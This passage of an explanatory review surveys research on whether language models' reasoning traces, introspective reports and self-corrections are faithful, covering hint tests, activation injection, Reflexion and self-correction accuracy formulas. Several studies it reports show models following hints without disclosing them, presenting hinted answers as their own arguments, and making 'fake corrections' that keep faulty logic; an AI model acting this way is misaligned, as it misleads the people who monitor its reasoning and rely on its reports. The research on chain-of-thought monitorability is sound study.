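Recent versions of the test suggest that the end of a chain, where a model tends to check its work, often matters least. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds the point in a chain after which the model would already give its final answer, then alters numbers before or after that point. On competition mathematics, changes before that point did the most damage. Later steps had little or no effect on the answer, even where the text challenged or rechecked it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that the last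 15% to 30% of the chain had negligible influence on the tasks it examined.

This pattern varies by task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested the effect of cutting reasoning steps in eight open-weight models on seven benchmarks. Late steps were mostly unnecessary on tasks with simple answers, but on tasks that needed more calculation, cutting them removed useful computation.

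*RFEval* (2026), which also edits the reasoning, found that high accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness, and that reinforcement learning after pretraining can reduce faithfulness.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a different test, in which models proposed an edit to the input that would change their own decision and the experimenters checked whether it did. Larger models' edits worked more often. Prompting the models to build the edits around a rationale made the edits look more like human explanations but work less often. A developer who refines a reflection prompt until the reflections read well could be making them less faithful.

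### Can models detect their own internal states?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's activations and ask it what it detects. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To represent a concept such as "dust", he recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the result to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about.

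A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before the concept word appeared in its output, and then named the concept. If the word had appeared first, the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some variants trained to avoid refusals reported injections that had not happened.

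In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model denied detecting it, even though the concept had shaped its reply: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to what reflection requires. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. By default, Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model said it had meant to write it. So its account depended partly on its earlier activations, not just the visible text, but it was still false because Lindsey had written the word.

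Other groups have since found similar effects in open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model and found no false positives in 30 and 50 control trials. With so few trials, the true false-positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple".

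*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 concepts into Google's Gemma 3 27B. Even at the best overall settings, the model detected more than half of the concepts less than 32% of the time.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) raises the possibility that injections simply make a model more likely to answer yes. In its experiments, yes answers to unrelated, confusing questions rose by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under one prompt, yes answers to the question about injection rose by 39.1 points, so a general shift would not explain the whole effect there. Lindsey found no such shift on his control questions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where the model locates it.

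These experiments are good evidence that a model's reports about itself are not always invented, but they don't show that a model can explain a decision. Detecting a strong, artificial disturbance is much easier than identifying which of many ordinary influences determined a choice, and models fail at the easier task most of the time. Lindsey also warns that models may make up the details they add to a correct detection.

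### When the reasoning has to be in the text

Written reasoning may well be more informative than the hint tests suggest. In those tests, a model can usually follow the hint in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that a model has to work through a task in writing when the task is too hard to do otherwise. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sydney Von Arx as reaching a similar conclusion.

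*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical version for tasks whose steps must be done in order, such as the cup-swapping problem. If an experimenter replaces the chain of thought with text that does not depend on its contents, the model's accuracy falls to what it could achieve without the chain. On the most strictly sequential tasks, its accuracy therefore depends entirely on what it wrote.

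Emmons and colleagues tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 60 graduate-level science questions per model. Simple hints stated a wrong answer, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it.

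All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance. Two models followed simple hints without disclosing them at a rate 3 percentage points above the no-hint baseline, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 38 points. With complex hints, the gap fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always disclosed them.

This result is good news for anyone who reads chains of thought to see what a model is doing, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the model failed to work out the complex hint or became less willing to follow it once it had to reason openly. How hard a task must be before a model needs to write its reasoning down also varies between models. Dhoot and colleagues compared accuracy with and without a chain of thought and found that most models needed one to multiply large numbers, while Opus 4.8 barely did.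 Evidence from one model therefore doesn't carry over to its successor.

Models also tended to write out their reasoning when they didn't need to, which Dhoot and colleagues suspect is a habit from training. They compared successive versions of one model, OLMo 3, and found that training can change such habits. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and openly followed the hint anyway. After further training on preferences between answers, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own.

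An imperfect chain of thought can still be useful to a monitor (a person or program that reads it for signs of trouble) if it reveals trouble often enough. It is uncertain whether chains of thought will continue to do so. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The argument from necessity also gives much less reason to trust reflections than chains of thought. Reasoning written before a decision may have been needed to reach it, but a reflection written after the run can't have been needed for any decision in that run, so the real cause need not appear in it. For a developer who wants to know why an agent acted, what it wrote beforehand is a better place to start.

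### Lessons that correct the wrong thing

Suppose an agent orders parts and tends to pick whichever supplier comes first on the list. The parts arrive late. In its reflection, the agent writes that it chose the supplier for its promised delivery time, and it stores the lesson that such promises are unreliable. On the next run it picks the first supplier again and also ignores delivery times, which may have been useful. The lesson sounds sensible and responds to a real failure, but the promised delivery time had no part in the original decision.

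Rereading the log would not reveal the error, because the log contains the delivery times and the list order side by side. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that no reader of a finished log, human or model, can tell a cause of failure from something that only accompanied it. For example, it cites a study of 150 runs in which agents often failed to verify their work in successful runs too.

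The paper's proposed standard is to restore the agent to a saved state, change only the part of its history cited as the reason for the decision, and let it continue. For the parts agent, that would mean rerunning the choice with different delivery times, and then with the list in a different order. Each version needs several runs, since a single different choice could be due to chance.

Most agents don't do this before storing a lesson, and their diagnoses are often wrong. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, on 1,821 annotated runs by other agents. The models judged correctly about 94% of the time whether a run had room for improvement. But when they also had to locate and diagnose the failure, both passed on fewer than 30% of the runs. Only a fully correct reflection was strongly associated with avoiding the failure later. This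 is a correlation, and newer models may do better, but it suggests that noticing a failure does little to help an agent that misidentifies the cause.

A program can do part of the diagnosis. In *Honest Lying* (2026), which examines false memories in Reflexion-style agents, a simple parser picks out actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and the model has to explain those instead of choosing which failures to explain. The listed failures did happen, but the model still writes the explanation of why.

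## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes without outside feedback?

Diagnosing a failed run is hard because the cause may be anywhere in a long log. Correcting a single answer seems easier, since the model only has to reread its answer and fix any errors. This intrinsic self-correction also needs no tests, tools or reviewers. In 2023, several papers reported large gains from having models revise their answers, but some of those gains depended on information that a model would not normally have.

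### The 2023 experiments

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again with the review in its prompt. Their questions included school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions, on which an earlier paper had reported that revision raised accuracy by about 7 and 15 percentage points, respectively. They measured accuracy with and without the help of an answer key.

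| Model and questions | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised once without it | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

In the earlier experiments, including some of those on Reflexion, software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Under this arrangement, even guessing with no insight into the mistakes improves accuracy. If a model gets 75% of four-option questions right and guesses on the rest among the options it has not yet tried, its accuracy rises to 83% after one retry and 92% after two.

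Without the answer key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer. GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, so it must have abandoned about half of its right answers, or more if it also corrected some wrong ones. Rewording the review prompt changed the size of the loss but did not produce a gain. Llama-2 started at 62% on the mathematics problems and scored 43.5%, 46.5% or 58% after one round of review, depending on the wording.

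Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier comparisons had been unfair. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers, they reached 83.0% on the mathematics problems using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. In a writing task, the first-draft prompt had left out instructions that the revision prompt contained. With full instructions from the start, the first draft scored 81.8 and the revision 75.1.

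These results are dated as evidence about particular models, but the wider literature of the time supported the same conclusion. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which prompted models successfully corrected themselves using their own feedback, except on tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction.

### Newer models, and answers that are easy to check

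Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) looked for such tasks in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One was SAT (satisfiability), in which the model has to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. For example, "(A or not B) and (B or C)" is true if A and C are true. Finding a solution can take a very long search when there are many variables, but checking one only requires going through the brackets in turn.

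All five models tested improved on SAT when they revised their answers. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. On average, revision removed about 66% of a model's original errors. It also introduced few new ones, as no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a benchmark of difficult reasoning problems, two models gained significantly, one gained about a point, and two lost about a point or less. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models' scores rose.

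Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy the answers were to check in each of BBEH's sub-tasks. Revision produced larger average gains where answers were easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65, which supports their explanation of the SAT results. However, they chose tasks where they expected revision could help, so the overall gains don't represent an agent's typical work. They also left majority voting for future research, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the review itself.

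*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains on difficult questions. On average across several models, Self-Refine, a method that alternates critique and revision, raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 75.1% to 81.8% on competition mathematics. But Reflexion without external tools lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 86.5% to 67.6%.

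GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The starting accuracy of 18.6% is below that, which suggests that the first prompt got poor results from the models. Some of the GPQA gain may therefore be the kind that Huang and colleagues removed by writing a better first prompt. Tie and colleagues also used only about 100 questions per dataset, too few to measure small changes in a single model.

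### The condition for a gain

The balance between repairs and damage that applies to single reasoning steps also applies to whole answers. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and d the share of right answers that it damages. The accuracy after revision is then

p′ = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

The first term counts right answers that survive, and the second counts wrong answers that the model repairs. Subtracting p gives a change of (1 − p)c − pd, which is positive only if

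c/d > p/(1 − p)

A model that is right half the time improves its accuracy by revising its answers whenever its repair rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) exceeds its damage rate (the share of right answers it makes wrong). At 90% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than 9 times the damage rate, and at 99%, more than 99 times.

Claude Haiku 4.5 just missed this condition on multiple-choice BBEH. At first, 35% of its answers were right. Revision turned 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so c = 0.1275/0.65 ≈ 0.196 and d = 0.1325/0.35 ≈ 0.379. The new accuracy was 0.35 × 0.621 + 0.65 × 0.196 ≈ 0.345, or 34.5%. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, which could easily be chance, but 26% of all answers switched between right and wrong.

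On SAT, the same model damaged no right answers and repaired about 74% of wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. At that repair rate, revision would have raised accuracy as long as the model damaged less than about 24% of its right answers.

The same calculation for all five models on multiple-choice BBEH, using the figures from Stav and colleagues, gives the following:

| Model | Right before | Repair rate c | Damage rate d | c/d | c/d needed for a gain | Right after |
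|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.8% | 11.8% | 35.1% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 11.5% | 8.3% | 1.38 | 0.64 | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 26.7% | 23.2% | 1.15 | 0.72 | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 7.2 | 5.25 | 85.1% |

DeepSeek V3.1 corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but DeepSeek's accuracy rose and Haiku's didn't, because DeepSeek left most of its right answers unchanged. Gemini 3 Pro Preview changed very few right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy still rose only about one point. If Gemini had corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at DeepSeek's rates, its accuracy would have fallen from 84% to 79%.

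Revision can turn right answers into wrong ones, so a developer who measures only how many mistakes an agent fixes can make the agent worse. To find out how often this happens, the developer also has to run the revision step on answers that were already right.

### What happens after many rounds?

An agent may revise an answer repeatedly. If c and d stay the same in every round, the accuracy after round t + 1 is

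pₜ₊₁ = c + (1 − c − d)pₜ

The accuracy stops changing when it reaches c/(c + d), and each round multiplies the remaining distance from that value by 1 − c − d. The starting accuracy affects how long this takes but not the final accuracy. Revision raises accuracy if the model starts below c/(c + d) and lowers it if the model starts above, which is equivalent to the earlier condition.

For Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice BBEH, the long-run accuracy is 0.196/(0.196 + 0.379), or about 34%, so more rounds wouldn't help. For DeepSeek V3.1 it is about 58%, well above the 42.8% it reached after one round. Both figures assume that the rates stay the same in later rounds, which Stav and colleagues did not test.

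Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same equation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, where they call 1 − d the "confidence level" and c the "critique score". They estimated both from one round of revision, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and report a close match for eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy converged to the same final value even when they artificially changed the starting accuracy. When they used an answer key to protect right answers, accuracy climbed towards 100%. The formula predicts this, because when d = 0 the long-run accuracy is 1 for any repair rate above zero. The formula also explains why early self-correction methods looked so good when they used an answer key.

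Constant rates are a strong assumption. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 questions wrong, repairs 20 of them in its first review and could never repair the other 20. If it never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%, because the repair rate in the first review was 0.5. But accuracy stops at 80%, because the mistakes left after one review are the ones the model is worst at finding.

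Yang and colleagues report that the rates stayed roughly constant in their data, but they showed the model only its latest answer in each round. The theory may not describe an agent that rereads all its earlier drafts and critiques.

### Are stronger models' mistakes harder to fix?

More accurate models need a better ratio of repairs to damage, and the few mistakes they make may also be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested this with three older models on 500 of the more complex problems from a school mathematics benchmark. Each model tried to correct the solutions it had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% of the problems right at first and repaired 5 of its 30 wrong solutions, or 17%. GPT-3.5 got 66% right and repaired 27% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and repaired 29%.

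Li's explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to correct on review than arithmetic slips. When the models classified their own errors, GPT-3.5 classed 62% as calculation errors, while DeepSeek-Chat classed only 22% that way.

This idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek-Chat's repair rate is based on only 30 errors, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of the other two models. The error types are also doubtful, since a model that has misunderstood a problem may also misjudge what went wrong. Li concludes that hints about the location of an error hurt all three models, but in the paper's results, DeepSeek-Chat repaired 8 errors with hints and 5 without.

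Li tested revision only on wrong solutions, so we don't know how often it would have made right ones wrong, or whether revising every solution would have helped overall. By the formula, DeepSeek-Chat would have gained only if revision made fewer than about 1% of its right solutions wrong. For GPT-3.5, the limit was almost 14%.

The experiment also measured error detection separately from correction. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 10% of its wrong solutions incorrect, yet it repaired 29% of them when asked for a correction, presumably by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its wrong solutions and repaired 27%. An agent's report that it found no error is therefore weak evidence about what it could correct, and an agent that does find an error may still be unable to fix it.

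Experiments in which one model judges another better support the idea of deeper errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that judged them. Weaker writers often made surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, which made their solutions easier to reject. Stronger writers made fewer such errors.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) kept the judge model fixed and varied only the model writing the answers, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. As the writer improved, the judge became more likely to miss its wrong answers. These results don't show that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves, because in self-correction the writer and critic are the same model and improve together. But the better critic also faces errors that are harder to catch, so developers can't assume that self-correction will improve as fast as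 accuracy does.

### Later attempts within a chain of thought

Reasoning models often write several complete solutions in one chain of thought. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution with the later ones for five open-weight models on competition mathematics and GPQA.

In all ten combinations of model and benchmark, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right after the first solution. Qwen3-32B came closest to an equal number of each on the mathematics problems. Excluding cases where every solution was right, it went from right to wrong in 13.0% of cases and from wrong to right in 7.1%. It therefore corrected about 8% of its wrong first solutions, which was the highest rate of the ten, and the lowest was about 1%.

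These findings are less encouraging than those of *First Try Matters*, in which the text after the first candidate answer raised accuracy slightly. The difference may come from the models involved or from the method used to separate one solution from the next.

Jiang and colleagues also traced how errors spread. Language models marked the errors in each chain and judged which earlier error had led to each one. The errors formed what looked like a set of trees, with one early mistake at the root of many later ones. Correcting only the later mistakes didn't stop new ones from appearing. New mistakes appeared more slowly when the root was corrected, even after it had already led to others.

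The team then inserted text telling Qwen3-8B that an early step contained an error. The model properly corrected the error 67% of the time while it was still on its first solution, but only about 5% of the time in later solutions. In those later solutions, it refused to make the correction in 31% of cases, and in 64% it made what the paper calls a "fake correction", changing the wording but continuing with the same faulty logic. A developer reading such a chain would think the error had been corrected.

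### When there is no single right answer

Most of these experiments used questions with one correct answer. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a task with many possible answers but strict rules. Eight models from late 2024 and 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to write new trick questions for a psychology test. One well-known question on this test asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each new question needed a similarly tempting wrong answer and could not copy a published test item.

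Three language models judged the questions, and any question that failed went back to its author. In most conditions the author wrote an explanation of the failure or advice to itself before trying again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%.

The judges told the model which questions had failed, so this was not purely intrinsic self-correction, and reflection could not damage answers that had already passed. All of the gain therefore came from repairing failed answers, at a rate of 0.21/0.77, or about 27%. That is only slightly above the 23% that passed at the first attempt, so much of the gain could have come from simply trying again.

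The average combines two different tasks. When the models had to invent questions, their first-time pass rate was 17% and their repair rate only about 13%. When they could adapt existing trick questions from outside the test, the rates were 29% and 44%, so second attempts did better than we would expect from starting over.

Telling a model to replace its failed questions, without any reflection, worked about as well as having it write instructions or keywords for itself first. Having it explain the failure did better by roughly one question. When a second attempt failed, it broke the same type of rule as the first attempt 85% of the time, compared with the roughly 75% expected if failures had followed the general mix of rule violations.

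In one case, o4-mini cited the rule against copying, wrongly concluded that a famous riddle about lily pads was not on the test, and submitted it. On the second attempt, it defended the choice and submitted the riddle again. The judges agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the lily-pad case shows that a model can write down the right rule in its reflection and still break it.

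### The same mistake in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't know better or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting the same mistake in different places. In the simplest example, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appears either at the start of the model's own reply or in the user's message, and the model continues from there. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it had the knowledge and didn't apply it.

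Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's text)/(accuracy with the mistake in the user's text)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

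Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of mistakes in its own text without "Wait" and 87% with it, slightly more than in reasoning mode. The word contains no information about the mistake, so the model must already have been able to correct it.

These mistakes were planted, however, and the model would never have made many of them. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they could have caught in their own text, because a model may have known enough to catch a mistake but missed it both in its own text and in the user's. Still, these rates are far below 64.5%, so developers shouldn't expect to remove most real errors by relabelling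 a model's work as someone else's.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also planted mistakes, but they stress how often models recover. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had a second model alter a detail, and let the first continue. In one problem, overtime paid 1.2 times the normal rate, and the second model changed this to 1.5 in the solution. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the wrong wage, then noted that the problem gave the rate as 1.2 and recalculated.

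Recovery varied widely between models. On school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.4% normally and 89.3% with the planted mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the much smaller Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the planted mistakes may be unusually easy to spot. In the overtime example, the question contained the correct figure, but a model that misunderstood a question would have no such evidence of its mistake.

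### Blind spots that writer and critic share

Starting a new session is a simple way to make a model's own work look like someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* proposes this and expects it to avoid the blind spot that Tsui found, but does not measure the blind spot directly.

A new session doesn't change what a model knows, and hiding who wrote an answer isn't enough to stop the model from favoring its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a new context and without being told which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for some judges being more lenient and some errors being more convincing.

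Repeating the review may not help much either, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows mathematically. If one review accepts a particular wrong answer with probability α, that answer passes k reviews with probability αᵏ. The overall rate at which wrong answers pass is the average of αᵏ over all of them.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. If every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted in each review (α = 0.3), only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, will pass five independent reviews. But if the reviewer always accepts the same 30% and always rejects the rest, 30% will pass however many reviews there are. Each added review is also another chance to reject a right answer. If each review independently rejects 5% of right answers, five reviews will reject about 23% of them.

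A developer can't use the average to tell these situations apart, and tests on artificial errors may be misleading. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* therefore argues for measuring α on the writer's own mistakes, since a critic may be excellent at finding random errors but poor at finding the writer's.

### Can training improve self-correction?

Much of the failure to correct planted mistakes seems to come from training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in datasets of example answers used to train models. A typical example contained none in the ordinary datasets, but in two large collections written by reasoning models it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections shrank its blind spot by 76%. The tests were largely mathematical but over 98% of the examples were not, so the model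 had probably learned a general habit of correction rather than new facts.

Models can also be trained directly to check their own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after such training. They also needed fewer tokens to solve problems, which the paper presents as a sign that they checked their work when they suspected an error rather than routinely. Two other methods, SCoRe and S²R, teach models to revise using reinforcement learning and training signals for checking.

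A separate review may add little when a model already checks its work while reasoning. Tie and colleagues found only marginal gains for reasoning models overall, although one of them, QwQ, improved considerably on most datasets. Reasoning models may still be able to correct themselves, but they may have fixed the easy mistakes before giving an answer, leaving the hard ones for the review.

Another approach is to choose which answers to revise. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) studies a gate that makes this choice before a second attempt. By the formula, a gate helps if it sends a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones for revision. Suppose a gate for Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice BBEH sent 80% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones for revision, and the repair and damage rates for those answers stayed the same. Accuracy after revision would be about 40%,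 up from 34.5% without a gate. But the gate has to detect answers that are probably wrong, which is hardest when the model has misunderstood the question and is confident in its answer.

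## What do agents gain from lessons written after real feedback?

A model that reviews its work without outside information has to guess which answers are wrong, and it can change correct answers to wrong ones. External feedback reduces the guessing because the agent has evidence of a mistake, such as a program crash or a website rejecting an order, before it writes its reflection. Reflexion, a method from 2023, turns such evidence into lessons for the next run. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) still lists it among the standard ways for agents to critique and refine their plans.

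### How Reflexion works

In Reflexion, an actor attempts a task and an evaluator scores the run. If the run fails, a self-reflection model reads the log, the score and any earlier lessons, then writes a new lesson. The software resets the task, and the actor tries again with the lessons in its prompt. This continues until the evaluator accepts a run or the actor has no attempts left.

The agent keeps only its latest lessons, usually one to three, because the models of 2023 accepted only short prompts. It carries nothing else from one run to the next.

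Shinn and colleagues used a different evaluator for each kind of task. ALFWorld, a household simulation, reports only when a task is complete, so a simple rule triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, software compared each answer with an answer key. For programming problems, the model wrote up to six tests and the software ran them. These tests are less reliable than an answer key because the model may misunderstand the problem and write incorrect tests.

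### The 2023 results

In ALFWorld, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds of learning. That was 22 percentage points better than the same agent retrying without lessons, which stopped improving after six or seven attempts. The programming results, all with GPT-4, were mixed:

| Benchmark | One attempt | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
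| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, hard problems in Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The doubling on LeetCode was a gain of three problems out of 40. On WebShop, where an agent must find and buy products that match a customer's request, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They concluded that Reflexion works poorly on tasks that need a lot of exploration. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

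### What did the gains depend on?

GPT-4 alone scored about 80% on both Python benchmarks. Reflexion raised its score on HumanEval but lowered it on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the tests the model wrote for itself. Programs that passed these tests were still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP. The agent stopped revising once its tests passed, so it submitted these faulty programs.

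That explains why Reflexion gained little on MBPP, but not why accuracy fell, since accepting a wrong first draft leaves accuracy unchanged. Unless the fall was due to chance, a more likely cause is false alarms, in which correct programs fail the model's tests. Of the MBPP programs that failed these tests, 59% were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. If these rates apply to first drafts, then for every 100 HumanEval problems the model revised about 19 wrong programs and 13 correct ones. For every 100 MBPP problems, it revised about 7 wrong programs and 9 correct ones, so revision could break more programs than it could fix.

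Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed on the 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no written reflection, it solved 60% again. With both, it solved 68%. This suggests that the agent used the tests to tell when to revise and the written explanation to help decide what to change. However, the gain from 60% to 68% is only four problems, so the evidence is weak.

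In a similar comparison on HotpotQA, an agent that reread its last attempt along with a written reflection on it was 8 percentage points more accurate than one that reread only the attempt.

The mug-and-lamp example suggests a simpler way for lessons to help: they can record useful facts even when they misdiagnose the failure. The first run went wrong when the agent, holding the mug, tried to go to desk 1, where it already was. The simulator replied "Nothing happens", and the agent left for desk 2. In its lesson, the agent wrongly blamed the order of its search, but it also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1.

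That location was useful because the second run took place in the same room. In a different house, the agent would have only the doubtful advice to look for the lamp first.

### Lessons written with the answer in view

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, reported gains from reflection for all nine models they tested on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. But before a model reflected on a wrong answer, they showed it the right one. They then deleted the answer's letter and wording from the reflection and gave what was left to the model for a second attempt. One control condition told the model only that it had been wrong. GPT-4's results were as follows:

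| What GPT-4 read before its second attempt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No second attempt | 78.6% |
| Only that its answer was wrong | 82.7% |
| Keywords for the type of error | 83.2% |
| General advice | 84.0% |
| Instructions for solving the problem | 84.9% |
| An explanation of the error | 87.6% |
| A worked solution | 92.5% |
| All of the above reflections | 93.2% |
| All of them, with the answer left in | 97.1% |

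Most of the gain came from reflections that could reveal the answer indirectly. Renze and Guven acknowledge this kind of leakage: a worked solution to an arithmetic problem still points to the result after the final number is deleted. Agents given general advice, which reveals much less, scored only 1.3 points higher than agents told only that they had made a mistake. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 0.2 points above that control, even with all the reflections together.

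The models also retried only their wrong answers, so their scores couldn't fall. When told only that an answer was wrong, GPT-4 corrected 41 of its 214 wrong answers, or 19%, while picking at random from four options would have corrected 25%. The experiment shows that models can use detailed hints about a question, but those hints were written from the correct answer, which an agent at work rarely has.

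### Critiques that use tools

A tool can supply evidence without supplying the answer. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, had models consult one before criticising their own work. For factual questions, the model wrote a Google query and read up to 400 characters from the top result. For mathematics problems, it wrote a program and saw the program's output or error message. It then revised its answer, for at most three or four rounds. To measure what the tools contributed, Gou and colleagues repeated the process without them. These are the results for ChatGPT:

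| Questions | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA, factual | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA, factual | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
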